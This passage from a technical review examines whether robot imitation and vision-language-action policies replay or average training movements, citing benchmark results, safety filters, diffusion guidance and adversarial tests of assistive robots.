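Thirty demonstrations are very few, and He and colleagues expect larger datasets to produce more generalisation. In a toy problem, they trained a network with about 9.5 million weights to generate points on the outline of a star. With 20 training points, it reproduced those points, and with 100,000, it filled in the whole outline. On an ellipse, it filled short gaps between training points but not long ones.

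In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a synthetic task to measure this dependence. Each observation and each action consisted of 16 numbers. For any observation, one number in the action had to fall within one of four valid intervals, and the other 15 could take any value. Because those 15 were random, a policy could reproduce all 16 numbers of a training action only by memorising it.

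With 1,000 training pairs and one action per observation, the policy mostly reproduced the stored action when it received a training observation, and it used only one of the four valid intervals. Copying became rarer as observations moved away from the training data, even though the policy still gave nearly the same action each time it received a given observation. This suggests that a simple lookup is not the whole explanation, because a lookup table would return exact copies at any distance. With 100,000 pairs, copying almost disappeared and the policy used all four intervals.

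A large robot dataset may still have few or no examples of a particular shape. For example, it could contain a hundred thousand recordings of thin posts and none of thick ones. The synthetic task did not test this kind of gap, so it is uncertain whether a policy trained on plenty of data would return to copying training movements when it encounters such a shape.

### When the object is somewhere else

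The behaviour of large vision-language-action models looks much like replay. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) modified the LIBERO tasks, in which the test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes. It changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Models that succeeded in more than 90 per cent of the standard tests nearly always failed when objects changed places. OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. The stronger π0.5 reached 38 per cent in one of the four groups of tasks and less in the others.

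The arm often reached for the place where the object had stood in training. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm closed its gripper on empty air. When they put a tin of soup in the bottle's place, it picked up the soup. The arm also moved in nearly the same way when they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters.

This is strong evidence that the models relied on familiar positions, but weaker evidence about whether they averaged training movements. LIBERO has 50 demonstrations per task in almost the same layout, so their average is nearly the same as any one of them. An arm that reaches for the old position could be repeating one movement or producing the average. The cup test distinguishes these explanations better because its training positions were spread across the table.

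Other results show that the models do not repeat a movement blindly. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced all camera images with black frames, and success fell almost to zero. A robot that repeated a fixed movement without looking should still have succeeded in the familiar layout, unless the black frames triggered some other movement. In the main tests, which varied seven properties of the scene, several models coped well with extra objects but failed much more often when the target was in a new place. Fei and colleagues conclude that these models had learned the target's usual position more than its appearance.

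Success also fell by between 45 and 88 percentage points across ten models when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose. Repeating training movements could contribute to this. If each action is a movement relative to the gripper's current position, a gripper that starts 5 cm too far left and repeats the recorded steps also finishes 5 cm too far left. More recent scores are higher. *JevVLA* (2026) reports two versions of a model that succeeded in about 65 per cent of tests with changed starting poses, compared with 82 and 84 per cent with changed object layouts.

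### A policy that receives object positions

Position changes remain difficult on LIBERO-PRO. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) describes a policy trained on the standard tasks that succeeded in 93 per cent of tests with reworded instructions but in 18 per cent of tests with changed positions.

In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) changed both the training data and the policy's input. Their software split each demonstration into phases, such as approaching and grasping, then moved and turned the object and recalculated the gripper's path relative to it. They kept only the new demonstrations that completed the task in simulation, which left about 132,600 for training. A separate vision module gave the policy a list of objects and their positions, typically accurate to within 3 mm. The policy also received information from the camera images.

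Averaged over all kinds of change, the smaller version of RageVLA scored 0.72 and the larger 0.73, compared with 0.53 for π0.5, the best published vision-language-action model in the comparison. These averages understate how differently the models behave. OpenVLA averaged 0.52 even though it solved none of the tests with changed positions or tasks, because the movements it learned in training still work when only the colours or the wording change. On changed positions, the smaller RageVLA scored between 0.36 and 0.94, depending on the group of tasks. In the group where it scored 0.36, π0.5 scored 0.38.

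In another test, the object to be picked up stood a set distance from its usual place. Each cell gives the success rates for displacements along the table's two axes, with 200 attempts per direction.

| Displacement | π0.5 | RageVLA, smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91% and 92% | 98% and 99.5% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% and 61% | 88% and 94% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% and 18.5% | 90.5% and 83.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% and 7% | 86.5% and 49.5% |
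| 35 cm | 0% and 0% | 44.5% and 26% |

At 35 cm, half of the attempts in each direction were impossible, for example because the object was out of reach. The figures for π0.5 also don't fit exact replay. An arm that repeated a recorded grasp would almost certainly miss an object 14 cm away, yet π0.5 succeeded in about 60 per cent of attempts at that distance. It seems to adjust its movement over short distances but not over longer ones.

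To check whether RageVLA used the positions it received, Singh and Kanjilal gave each object in the list another object's position and left the camera images unchanged. In the original layouts, success fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent. A policy that replayed familiar movements should have done well in those layouts, so this is good evidence that the listed positions guided the arm. The result also means that a serious error in the vision module can misdirect the arm even when the camera image is correct.

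The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the varied demonstrations from that of the position list, and π0.5 had trained only on the original demonstrations. RageVLA's results come from a single training run in simulation. Its vision module recognises only LIBERO's objects, so an unfamiliar obstacle or a person would not appear in the position list.

### Changes during the task and changes of shape

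In all of these tests, the scene was different from the start, whereas *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changed it while the arm was moving. The study created 8,000 pairs of attempts, and within each pair the arm carried out identical actions until its gripper came close to a chosen object. One attempt then continued normally, while in the other the simulator made a single change, such as moving the target or inserting an obstacle.

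All fourteen policies did worse after the change, losing 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Moving the target or its destination was especially harmful, reducing success by 21.2 to 52.4 points. Delay could be part of the problem, since a policy that plans several actions at once may carry out old ones before it gets a new observation. But the loss remained when the researchers varied how often the policies received new observations. The failures could mean that the arm keeps following its original plan, or that the policy detects the change but corrects badly.

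Inserted obstacles reduced success by only 1.8 to 8.3 points. The arms may still have hit the obstacles, because the score measures whether the robot completed the task, and a light collision doesn't always prevent that.

An object with a different shape can require a new grasp even in the same position. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* tested this with π0.5 after further training on one demonstration per task, with and without practice by reinforcement learning. Across four simulated tasks, practice raised success with the original objects from 25.8 to 92.5 per cent. When the researchers replaced an object with a differently shaped one of the same category, practice raised success from 6.3 to 29.0 per cent.

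Success rates varied widely around the average. With a differently shaped bowl, the practised policy still succeeded in 90.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 98.7 per cent for the original, because the same grasp worked. With a different mug, its success rate fell from 89.3 to 20.7 per cent, and in two tasks with tins and packets it fell below 3 per cent. In a separate test where two objects swapped places, the policy failed every time. A policy that repeats a practised movement would produce this pattern, succeeding wherever the old grasp still works on the new shape. But success rates alone can't confirm this explanation, since a grasp averaged from several similar ones would fail on the same objects.

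### How to tell the responses apart

The following test is inferred from this evidence, and none of the studies above ran it in full. An engineer would change one geometric property, such as the width of a post, in steps while keeping everything else fixed. At each step, the policy would receive the same observation many times with different random noise. The engineer would record the policy's outputs before any limits are applied, then repeat the test with the robot moving, because new observations can change its course.

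To help distinguish the explanations, an engineer can measure the outputs' spread, their size, and their distances from the mean training action and the nearest training trajectory. Dividing each part of an action by its standard deviation in the training data allows metres and degrees to be combined. Outputs and training trajectories should be compared over the whole movement, because a single action may resemble a recorded one by chance.

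| Explanation | Spread | Distance from the mean training action | Distance from the nearest training trajectory | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode averaging between two routes | Small | Small if the mean covers only recordings of that scene | Large, with the output between two routes | Often smaller than on either route |
| Optimal constant solution, squared error | Small | Shrinks as the scene becomes stranger | Large, unless a recording lies near the mean | Approaches that of the mean |
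| Linear extrapolation | Small at each width | Usually grows with width | Usually grows with width | Grows or shrinks steadily, or stops at a limit |
| Trajectory replay | Small, or separate clusters around a few recordings | Shows no steady trend | Stays near zero | Matches a recorded movement |

Mode averaging should appear even in a familiar scene if the recordings of that scene conflict. The other explanations predict a difference between familiar and unfamiliar scenes. A diffusion policy that ignored the scene would choose at random among all recordings. Each output would then lie close to a training trajectory, as in replay, but repeated outputs would spread across the whole dataset.

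The training data must also make the predictions differ. Suppose the training posts are 10 to 20 cm wide, all widths are equally common, and the correct offset is half the width plus 10 cm. In 80 per cent of the recordings, a wall blocks the left and the operator passes on the right. In the other 20 per cent, the sides are reversed. The recorded offsets then range from 15 to 20 cm on either side, and their overall mean is 0.8 · 17.5 − 0.2 · 17.5 = 10.5 cm to the right.

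Now the robot meets posts 40 and 60 cm wide, with the right side open. The correct offsets are 30 and 40 cm. A policy that repeats its widest familiar detour outputs 20 cm both times. A policy that falls back to the constant answer outputs values that approach 10.5 cm. A policy that extends the correct line gets both offsets right, while one that has learned a slightly wrong slope has a larger error at the wider post. The first two policies both cause a collision, so the engineer needs the recorded offsets to tell them apart.

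A test for replay also needs a baseline, because an ordinary correct movement could pass for a copy when all good movements in a task are similar. Chia and colleagues compared their policies' outputs with fresh actions from the demonstrator, almost none of which were close enough to a training action to count as copies. Results should also be reported separately for each post width. A policy may adjust correctly to a slightly wider post, repeat an old detour at a much wider one and do something else beyond that, and a single average over all unfamiliar posts would hide these changes.

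## Unfamiliar obstacles: collisions in robot tests

Few tests with unfamiliar obstacles record enough of the robot's movement to diagnose why it collided. Most published results are just counts of collisions or successes, which fit several explanations equally well. Details such as what the training data contained, or whether a second program avoided the obstacle using the same sensor, can help rule out some of these explanations.

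### A humanoid among ladders and hanging tubes

Compton and colleagues trained their humanoid's navigation policy in simulated rooms, multi-storey buildings and outdoor areas. The obstacles had simple geometric shapes, some on the ground and some floating, and included railings and other thin parts. For the test, the researchers set up a real room in three ways. The first setup used solid convex objects, which count as familiar. The second used two ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out. The third used thin cardboard tubes hanging at head height, which the researchers chose as an especially hard case for the LiDAR.

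The robot walked between the same ten pairs of start and goal positions in each arrangement, once under the policy alone and once with a safety filter. The filter is a separate calculation that changes the policy's command when that command would bring the robot too close to something.

| Obstacles | Filter | Reached the goal | Collisions | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid and convex | Off | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.9 s |
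| Solid and convex | On | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6.7 s |
| Ladders with tubes | Off | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7.5 s |
| Ladders with tubes | On | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 11.0 s |
| Hanging tubes | Off | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5.5 s |
| Hanging tubes | On | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6.9 s |

Each condition had only ten trials, but all six collisions happened with the filter off. If the filter made no difference, each collision would have been equally likely in either condition, and the chance of this result would be 1 in 64.

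The robot reached its goal in every trial, even when it hit something on the way, so it never got stuck against a ladder. It probably brushed against a tube, perhaps because the policy steered around the ladder but misjudged its outline. This is only a guess, because the published paths show where the collisions happened but not the commands that led to them.

Some kinds of averaging are unlikely here. The policy was not trained on human recordings, so it had no conflicting recordings to average. In its second training stage it partly copied a simpler teacher policy, but the teacher received less information than the student, so the student did not have to average over information that only the teacher had. A constant response to unfamiliar input is also unlikely, because the policy reached the goal in all 20 trials among unfamiliar obstacles.

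### How a control barrier function works

The filter uses a control barrier function, which assigns a number h(p) to every position *p* of the robot. The number is positive in free space, zero at the edge of an obstacle and negative inside it. In the simplest version, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The software first enlarges every obstacle by the robot's radius so it can treat the robot as a point.

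The next step is to limit how quickly h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

The humanoid's filter uses α = 0.75 per second. If h is a distance, the robot may approach at up to 0.75 metres per second when it is one metre away and up to 0.3 when it is 40 cm away. At the edge it may not approach at all. If the robot always approaches as fast as the limit permits, then h(t) = h(0) · e^(−0.75·t), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

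Finally, the filter makes the smallest change to the policy's velocity that satisfies the limit:

v_safe = the *v* that minimises ‖v − v_policy‖², subject to ∇h · v ≥ −α · h

The gradient ∇h points away from the obstacle, the direction in which h rises fastest. Suppose the robot is 40 cm from the edge, and the policy commands 0.5 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.1 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the approach speed to 0.3 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the policy had commanded an approach speed of 0.2 m/s, the filter would have changed nothing.

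A filter like this does not plan a detour, so if the policy keeps heading for the exact middle of a post, the filter slows the robot almost to a stop in front of it. The humanoid always found a way past, but it took longer to pass the ladders with the filter on, and its times varied much more, with a standard deviation of 5.8 seconds instead of 1.7. The filter may have delayed it for a while in some trials.

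The distance to the nearest obstacle has a kink halfway between two obstacles, where the nearest one changes, so Compton and colleagues use a smooth function, h, instead. Their software removes the floor from the LiDAR points, marks the remaining points on a flat grid with 5 cm cells, and solves Poisson's equation for h over the free cells, with h fixed at zero along the edges. Because the grid is flat, a tube at head height also blocks the floor beneath it. This helped with the hanging tubes, but the researchers point out that it could also block a route the robot can use.

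The filter's success suggests that the fault lay in the policy rather than the sensor. Both used the same LiDAR, and the filter could avoid only tubes that had produced LiDAR points, so the sensor detected at least some of the tubes that the policy hit. The policy's first layers, which learned to compress LiDAR images from simulated scenes, may have discarded the information about the tubes, or the policy may have retained it and still steered badly. However, the robot took different paths with the filter on, so the LiDAR may have missed a tube in some of the trials that ended in a collision.

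### When the sensor misses the shape

A control barrier function filter protects the robot only from obstacles in the sensor data. Suppose a glass post returns no LiDAR points and the next surface behind it is a wall 3 metres from the robot. The filter would calculate h = 3 m and permit an approach at 0.75 · 3 = 2.25 metres per second. The humanoid's top forward speed is 1 metre per second, so the filter would leave the command unchanged and the robot would walk into the glass at full speed.

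Programs with no learned movements can also collide for this reason. In *Avoid Everything*, Fishman, Walsman and colleagues (2024) tested conventional motion planners, which search for a path and check every position along it against a map. The planners had to move a simulated robot arm to a target inside a set of cubbyholes or on a cluttered table. The map came from a single depth image taken from a random viewpoint, so parts of the scene were hidden. Two standard planners, RRTConnect and AIT*, collided on 45 to 49 per cent of the paths they found. A newer planner with a different mapping method collided on 22 to 23 per cent.

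These planners have no training movements to average or repeat. A learned policy that collided in half of the same scenes would have the same collision count, but the cause could be entirely different.

### A four-legged robot on changing maps

The limit on dh/dt also assumes that the robot can switch to a permitted velocity instantly. A robot that comes round a corner at 1 metre per second and finds an obstacle 40 cm away may need 60 cm to stop, so it may already be too close to stop in time.

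To deal with this, Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, have the filter predict a stopping manoeuvre before each command. The robot is a four-legged Unitree Go2 with a LiDAR that measures along 120 beams. The filter checks the predicted distance to each LiDAR point at 20 moments during the manoeuvre, which makes 2,400 distances. It combines these and some other safety margins, such as speed limits, into one number with a smooth minimum:

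softmin = −(1/κ) · log Σ e^(−κ·c)

Here *c* stands for each margin in turn, and a larger κ brings the result closer to the true minimum. With κ = 10, margins of 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.195. The result is never above the smallest margin, so if it is positive, every margin is positive. The filter therefore needs one constraint instead of thousands and can calculate the smallest correction with a formula.

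The training maps contained only cylinders with a radius of 60 cm. Cinun and Hu tested fixed policies on three new simulated maps, with 500 attempts on each. The low-shift map had more obstacles, still in rows, with the start and goal areas swapped. The medium-shift map had narrower passages between the rows. The high-shift map had cylinders of other sizes, a square obstacle and even tighter gaps. A "failure" is a collision with an obstacle, a fall or contact with the outer wall, and a "timeout" means the robot ran out of time.

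| Method | Low shift: success / timeout / failure | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a filter | 34.2 / 0 / 65.8% | 20.8 / 0 / 79.2% | 17.4 / 0 / 82.6% |
| SEA-Nav | 93.8 / 0 / 6.2% | 50.6 / 0 / 49.4% | 0 / 0 / 100% |
| CBF-RL | 61.2 / 13.6 / 25.2% | 46.2 / 17.2 / 36.6% | 31.0 / 15.4 / 53.6% |
| SAFTER | 98.8 / 0 / 1.2% | 88.6 / 0 / 11.4% | 61.4 / 0 / 38.6% |

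SEA-Nav and CBF-RL are earlier methods that also have filters. In 30 trials on each of two real maps, SAFTER succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time on the first map and 76.7 per cent on the second. The best competitor on each map succeeded 63.3 per cent of the time on the first and 16.7 per cent on the second.

SAFTER still failed in more than a third of attempts on the high-shift map, even with its filter on. The mathematical guarantee covers an idealised robot that corrects its velocity continuously, but the real program issues ten commands per second and a second network controls the legs. Success also depends on how the policy is trained. SAFTER normally trains the policy through the filter, so that it learns how each correction changes the outcome. When Cinun and Hu replaced the exact calculation of this effect with a crude one, success on the high-shift map fell from 61.4 to 6.2 per cent,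 although the filter corrected commands by the same rule.

The table does not show what kind of movement caused the failures. A policy might have repeated a detour that suited a 60 cm cylinder, given nearly the same forward command whatever the LiDAR detected, or chosen a gap that was too narrow, and each would count as a failure. The high-shift map also changed sizes, shapes and gaps together, so it is unclear how much the new shapes contributed. SEA-Nav's success had already fallen by 43 percentage points on the medium-shift map, where the main difficulty was narrower passages.

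### A box too high to climb

A robot can also fail at an unfamiliar obstacle by getting stuck in front of it. In *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints*, Vlastelica, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used simulated recordings of SOLO12, a small four-legged robot, with a target behind a box one metre square and 20 cm high. In some recordings the robot went round the box on the left, in others it went round on the right, and in others it climbed over. They trained a policy to imitate all the recordings, then tested it with boxes between 10 and 60 cm high.

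The robot tended to get stuck in front of boxes of 30 cm or more. Vlastelica and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards climbing. Missing information about the box's shape is an unlikely cause, because the policy's input included a height map of the surroundings.

The path alone is not enough to tell whether the policy averaged the left-hand and right-hand routes or repeated the recorded climb, because both lead straight at the box. Telling them apart would require comparing the leg movements with the recorded climbs, since an average of two walking routes should not contain climbing movements.

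The researchers also trained several versions of the policy to behave differently from one another while staying close to the recordings. One consistently went around the box on the left, which worked at every height. Another stayed in front of the highest box and, according to Vlastelica and colleagues, mostly tried to climb it. The robot seems to have repeated a movement that suited a 20 cm box, although this one was 60 cm high. A safety filter would not have helped the robot reach its target, because it was already standing still in the wrong place.

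### Robot arms that carried on regardless

Collisions are especially frequent when someone places an obstacle in the path of an arm whose demonstrations contained none. In *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies on a real arm with 50 obstacle-free demonstrations per task. Some policies output absolute gripper positions and others output relative steps. Both kinds moved a cube to its target in 20 of 20 trials on an empty table. When the researchers added one to four obstacles, the absolute policy completed the task without a collision in 2 of 80 trials and the relative policy in 0 of 80.

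The policies received a point cloud of the tabletop, so the obstacles should have been in their input. Replay is a more natural explanation for the failures than averaging. The demonstrations covered several ways of completing each task, so averaging was possible in principle, but diffusion policies can represent several alternatives, and these policies worked perfectly without obstacles. However, Wang, Xia and colleagues plot only the guided movements. They also count a dropped cube or a missed target as a failure, so some of the unguided failures may not have been collisions.

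In *BayesFP*, Sirigiri, Zhi and Ramos (2026) trained the vision-language-action model π0.5 further on 20 demonstrations of placing an object in a saucer, then put a mug in the way. The arm hit the mug in 98 per cent of trials but completed the task in all of them. It evidently continued to the saucer much as if the mug had not been there.

This is evidence against an extreme action, which would have carried the arm away from the saucer. But it does not distinguish a replay from an average if the 20 demonstrations were all much alike, as they are in LIBERO. Another task from the same group helps distinguish the two, although it involved no new shape. The demonstrations showed an object being placed in either of two mugs, and the test instruction specified the right-hand one. The unguided policy chose the correct mug in 72 per cent of trials, whereas a policy that averaged the two movements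 would have aimed between the mugs.

The same movement can fail when an obstacle is heavier or wider. Sirigiri and colleagues tested GR00T-N1.6, another vision-language-action model, in simulation with a cylinder in the path. The robot collided in every attempt but still completed the task in 58 per cent of them. In a two-arm handover task with a cylinder at the handover point, the robot collided in 94 per cent of attempts and succeeded in only 12 per cent.

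### Guiding a diffusion policy round the obstacle

Engineers can adjust a diffusion policy's actions to reduce collisions without changing its weights. Each time the policy removes some of the noise from an action, separate software predicts the arm's path, calculates how far it enters an obstacle, and adjusts the unfinished action to reduce this depth. Wang, Xia and colleagues penalize the square of the depth, so a path 4 cm inside an obstacle receives four times the penalty of one 2 cm inside.

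Their method differs from earlier ones in how it distributes the push. Suppose a planned movement has four positions, and only the third is inside an obstacle and needs to move 6 cm to the left. Point-wise guidance moves the third position and leaves the others where they are, which produces a sudden sideways jump and a jump back. If the actions are relative steps, however, the third position is the sum of the first three steps. The correction for step *j* is therefore

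g_j = −(h_j + h_(j+1) + … + h_H)

where h_i is the gradient of the obstacle cost at position *i*, and H is the number of positions. In the example, the first three steps receive the same push. If each shifts by 2 cm, the four positions move by 2, 4, 6 and 6 cm, and the arm begins its detour early. The policy continues to steer towards the target as it removes more noise and makes new plans.

The table gives the number of collision-free successes out of 20 trials.

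| Task and obstacles | Unguided, absolute | Unguided, relative | Point-wise guidance | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, one obstacle | 2 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Cube, two obstacles | 0 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Cube, three obstacles | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Cube, four obstacles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Pouring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Inserting a pen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Sock into drawer | 2 | 0 | 4 | 15 |

The new method also modeled the obstacles' shapes more exactly, but this made less difference than spreading the correction. With one obstacle, spreading the correction added 10 successes with the simple shapes and 14 with the exact ones. Switching from simple to exact shapes added 2 successes with point-wise guidance and 6 when the correction was spread.

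The researchers measured the obstacles by hand and chose the strength of the guidance separately for each scenario. The results therefore show that the policies could still do their tasks once a program with the correct geometry bent the path, but not that the robot could have found that geometry itself. The guidance also protected only a reference point on the gripper, and only in the horizontal plane, so the robot's elbow could still hit something.

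Guidance that is too weak has little effect, because each denoising step pulls the path back towards familiar movements. *CAPE* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a policy trained on 1,000 paths through an empty simulated scene. With weak guidance, the sampled paths stayed close to the obstacles and hit them. Medium guidance pushed neighbouring points on a path to opposite sides of an obstacle, and strong guidance produced contorted paths that the arm could not follow. The pull towards familiar movements could be one cause of trajectory replay.

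The remedy is to reuse the previous plan. The arm carries out the first two points of the plan, the software adds a little noise to the rest, and the policy removes that noise with guidance. Each new plan therefore starts from one that already bends round the obstacle, so weak guidance is enough.

Yang and colleagues' experiments also isolate the effect of missing geometry, because only the guidance, and not the policy, receives information about obstacles. In a simulated scene with 17 obstacles, a method that planned once collided in 33 per cent of attempts when the guidance had the complete scene, and in 64 per cent when it had only the view from a camera on the wrist. With CAPE, which plans again as the camera moves, the figures were 17 and 24 per cent. The policy and the obstacles were the same in both conditions, so incomplete perception caused the difference.

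Sirigiri and colleagues treat guidance as a problem of probability. Let p(x) be the probability of a movement *x* under the trained policy, and let J(x) be its cost, which is high for a collision. They aim to sample from

p_new(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(β·J(x))

with a negative β, so that costly movements become rare. Suppose the policy drives straight at the post in 90 per cent of its samples and passes at +15 cm in the other 10 per cent. If a collision costs 1 and β is −5, the weights are 0.9 · e^(−5) = 0.006 and 0.1, and about 94 per cent of the new samples pass safely. If the policy never passes at the side, there is nothing to favour. The method then falls back on pushing the path away from the obstacle, with the weaknesses described above.

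On the real arm, this method reduced the rate of collisions with the mug from 98 to 6 per cent, and the arm still completed every trial. In simulation, the success rate of the two-arm handover rose from 12 to 56 per cent. With a V-shaped obstacle, collisions fell from 48 to 14 per cent.

In one task, however, guidance increased collisions. When π0.5 had to take mugs off a shelf, a task absent from its training, the arm was in collision for 1.1 per cent of time steps without guidance and 9.9 per cent with it. Guidance also raised the success rate from 0 to 10 per cent. An arm that never lifts a mug may have few chances to hit the shelf, so a low collision rate can also come from a policy that hardly attempts the task.

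### Training on discovered collisions

Engineers can search for a policy's collisions in simulation and train it on the corrections, instead of correcting its actions during use. Fishman and colleagues did this for the robot arm in the cubbyholes and on the tables. Their policy first learned from more than a million planned movements. It then reached the target in over 99 per cent of test problems, but its paths collided with the scene in 6.4 per cent of cubbyhole problems and 11.3 per cent of table problems.

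The demonstrations contained no collisions, so they had no examples of correcting a path that was about to cause one. The researchers ran the trained policy in its training scenes and recorded where it first hit something. The arm had usually entered the obstacle only slightly, and an optimisation program could move it back out. The program then stored the situation just before the collision, together with the corrected position, as a new training example. At the post, a path offset by 8 cm enters the blocked zone by 2 cm, and the correction would shift it to just beyond 10 cm.

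The group then trained the policy further on a mix of these corrections and ordinary demonstrations, and repeated the search with the updated policy. This reduced the collision rates to 2.4 and 4.2 per cent. The group also used a form of DAgger, an older method in which an expert, here a motion planner, demonstrates what to do from situations the policy itself has reached. Together, the two methods reduced the rates to 0.5 and 1.0 per cent. A larger share of corrections reduced collisions further but made the arm less reliable at reaching its target.

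The final policy also handled hidden surfaces better than the conventional planners. With one depth image from a random viewpoint, it collided on 3.1 per cent of paths in the cubbyholes and 4.3 per cent on the tables. The planners treated anything missing from the map as free space, while the policy had learned from complete scenes, where surfaces usually continue beyond the visible part. This expectation helps with ordinary shelves but could misdirect the arm if a shelf has an unusual shape.

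SAFTER also trains a policy on corrections, but its filter makes these corrections before the robot hits anything. Both methods depend on what the simulator contains. Fishman and colleagues used the same rules to generate the training scenes and the new cubbyholes and tables for their simulated tests, so the low collision rates apply to new arrangements of familiar kinds of objects. The search would find a collision with a ladder with protruding tubes only if someone had put such a ladder into the simulator.

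## Unfamiliar human poses: tests with assistive robots

Unlike a ladder, a person may lean in, pull away or scratch an itch while a robot is moving nearby, sometimes because of what the robot has just done. Robots that dress or lift people also have to touch them, so they cannot simply keep a minimum distance. During dressing, the sleeve covers the arm that the robot has to follow.

In *One Policy to Dress Them All*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested the same policy on a manikin and on people. A robot arm pulled a sleeve up towards the shoulder, and a trial was a success if the garment covered a marker four-fifths of the way up the upper arm. The robot succeeded in all 50 trials with the manikin, but in only 57 per cent of 425 trials with 17 people. The people held five different arm poses and the manikin only one, but the success rate with people was lower even in the pose most like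 the manikin's. The researchers suspect that some participants' arms had sizes or shapes outside the training range, and that people moved without noticing.

### When a hidden arm seems to be in its usual place

The last of the four averages set out at the beginning was the pull of an unusual posture towards a typical one. Suppose a robot has to move its gripper over a seated person's forearm. In the training data, forearm heights average 80 cm with a variance of 100, which is a standard deviation of 10 cm. This person's forearm is at 110 cm, and a blanket partly hides it. The sensor happens to measure the correct height, but measurements through a blanket have a noise variance of 300, or a standard deviation of about 17 cm. If both spreads follow bell curves, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is

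80 + 100/(100 + 300) · (110 − 80) = 87.5 cm

The fraction is the weight given to the measurement, here a quarter. The other three quarters of the difference between this person and the average disappear, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

If the gripper crosses at 105 cm, the software predicts 17.5 cm of clearance above the forearm. The gripper actually passes under the forearm, 5 cm from its middle. If the forearm has a radius of 4 cm, the gap is 1 cm, which is too little for most grippers.

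An ordinary safety margin might not prevent this. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of √75, or about 8.7 cm, so a rule requiring two standard deviations of clearance would set the minimum at 17.3 cm and allow the path. A safety filter that uses the same estimate would also allow it.

Shrinkage improves the estimate for most people. Across the training population, it reduces the expected squared error from 300 to 75. It increases the error only for people whose forearm is more than about 22 cm from the average height, which is roughly one person in forty if the training data is representative. A robot that mainly helps people with stiff joints could meet such postures much more often. A clearer view reduces the shrinkage, and with a noise variance of 25 the estimate would be 104 cm.

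Conflicting recordings also cause problems when a model predicts where an arm will move next. If a hand at 90 cm is equally likely to rise to 110 cm or drop to 70 cm, a model trained with squared error predicts 90 cm, even though the hand will not stay there. A model that can represent both possible movements avoids this.

The assistive-robot studies below do not test either effect directly, because they report how well the robot did its task instead of comparing estimated limb positions with true ones. The more recent dressing policies also use point clouds without first fitting a skeleton, so they make no explicit estimate of posture. But a network trained on typical arms may still learn to act as if the hidden part of an arm were typical.

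A related problem is that software that generates human movement for training robots can produce a narrow range of movements. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated person to stand up with a robot's help. One part of the reward favoured movements that resembled motion-capture recordings of real people. Without an incentive for variety, the joint angles varied between attempts by only about 1.7 degrees. The researchers then gave the simulated person a random code at the start of each attempt and rewarded movements from which another network could recover the code. The variation rose to about 5.2 degrees, and the movements scored at least as well on the researchers' measure of realism. A robot trained with the first version would practise with little more than one way of standing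 up, although a narrow range of movements is not the same as a mean pose.

### Searching for ordinary movements that cause failures

Engineers can look for a policy's weak points by training a simulated person to make the robot fail. But almost any policy fails if the person may move in absurd ways. To avoid this, *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) introduces RIGID, a method that searches for natural-looking movements that still cause failures.

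In the simulated task, a robot arm has to scratch an itch on a seated person's forearm or upper arm, and only the person knows where the itch is. Both receive a reward for contact with the itch and lose reward for contact anywhere else on the body. The researchers first trained a simulated person and a robot together. They then fixed the person's behaviour and trained a new robot policy to help that person, and it succeeded almost every time.

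Next, they trained new simulated people to maximise

−R − λ · D

where R is the reward shared by person and robot, and D measures how far the person's movements depart from those of the original simulated person. A separate network estimated D after learning to distinguish the new movements from 40 recordings of the original ones, about ten minutes in all. The number λ sets how much natural movement matters.

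For example, suppose one movement does 0.9 units of harm and has a D of 4, while another does 0.6 and has a D of 1. With λ = 0.05, the first scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the second 0.55, so training favours the more harmful movement. With λ = 0.2, the scores are 0.1 and 0.4, so training favours the more natural one.

The researchers trained 54 simulated people for each robot policy, with different values of λ and different random starts. They plotted each simulated person's naturalness against the harm to the robot's performance, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and connected the outermost points to form a curve. A smaller area under this curve means a more robust policy. Even at naturalness values between 0.4 and 0.8, they found many failures. In some of the illustrated failures, the robot hit parts of the body it should have avoided, such as the head.

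They also compared different ways of training the robot:

| Training | Area under the curve (lower is better) | Success with ordinary movements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| Several simulated people during training | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which learns to recognise different behaviours | 0.668 | 95% |
| Standard policy, trained further on failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |

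He, Erickson and colleagues write that the existing robust methods improved on standard training, but in their table PALM has a worse area than the standard policy. Training with several simulated people reduced the area but led to more failures with ordinary movements. Further training on the discovered failures gave the best results on both measures. However, RIGID supplied both the training examples and the test cases, so the improvement may be smaller for failures that RIGID does not find.

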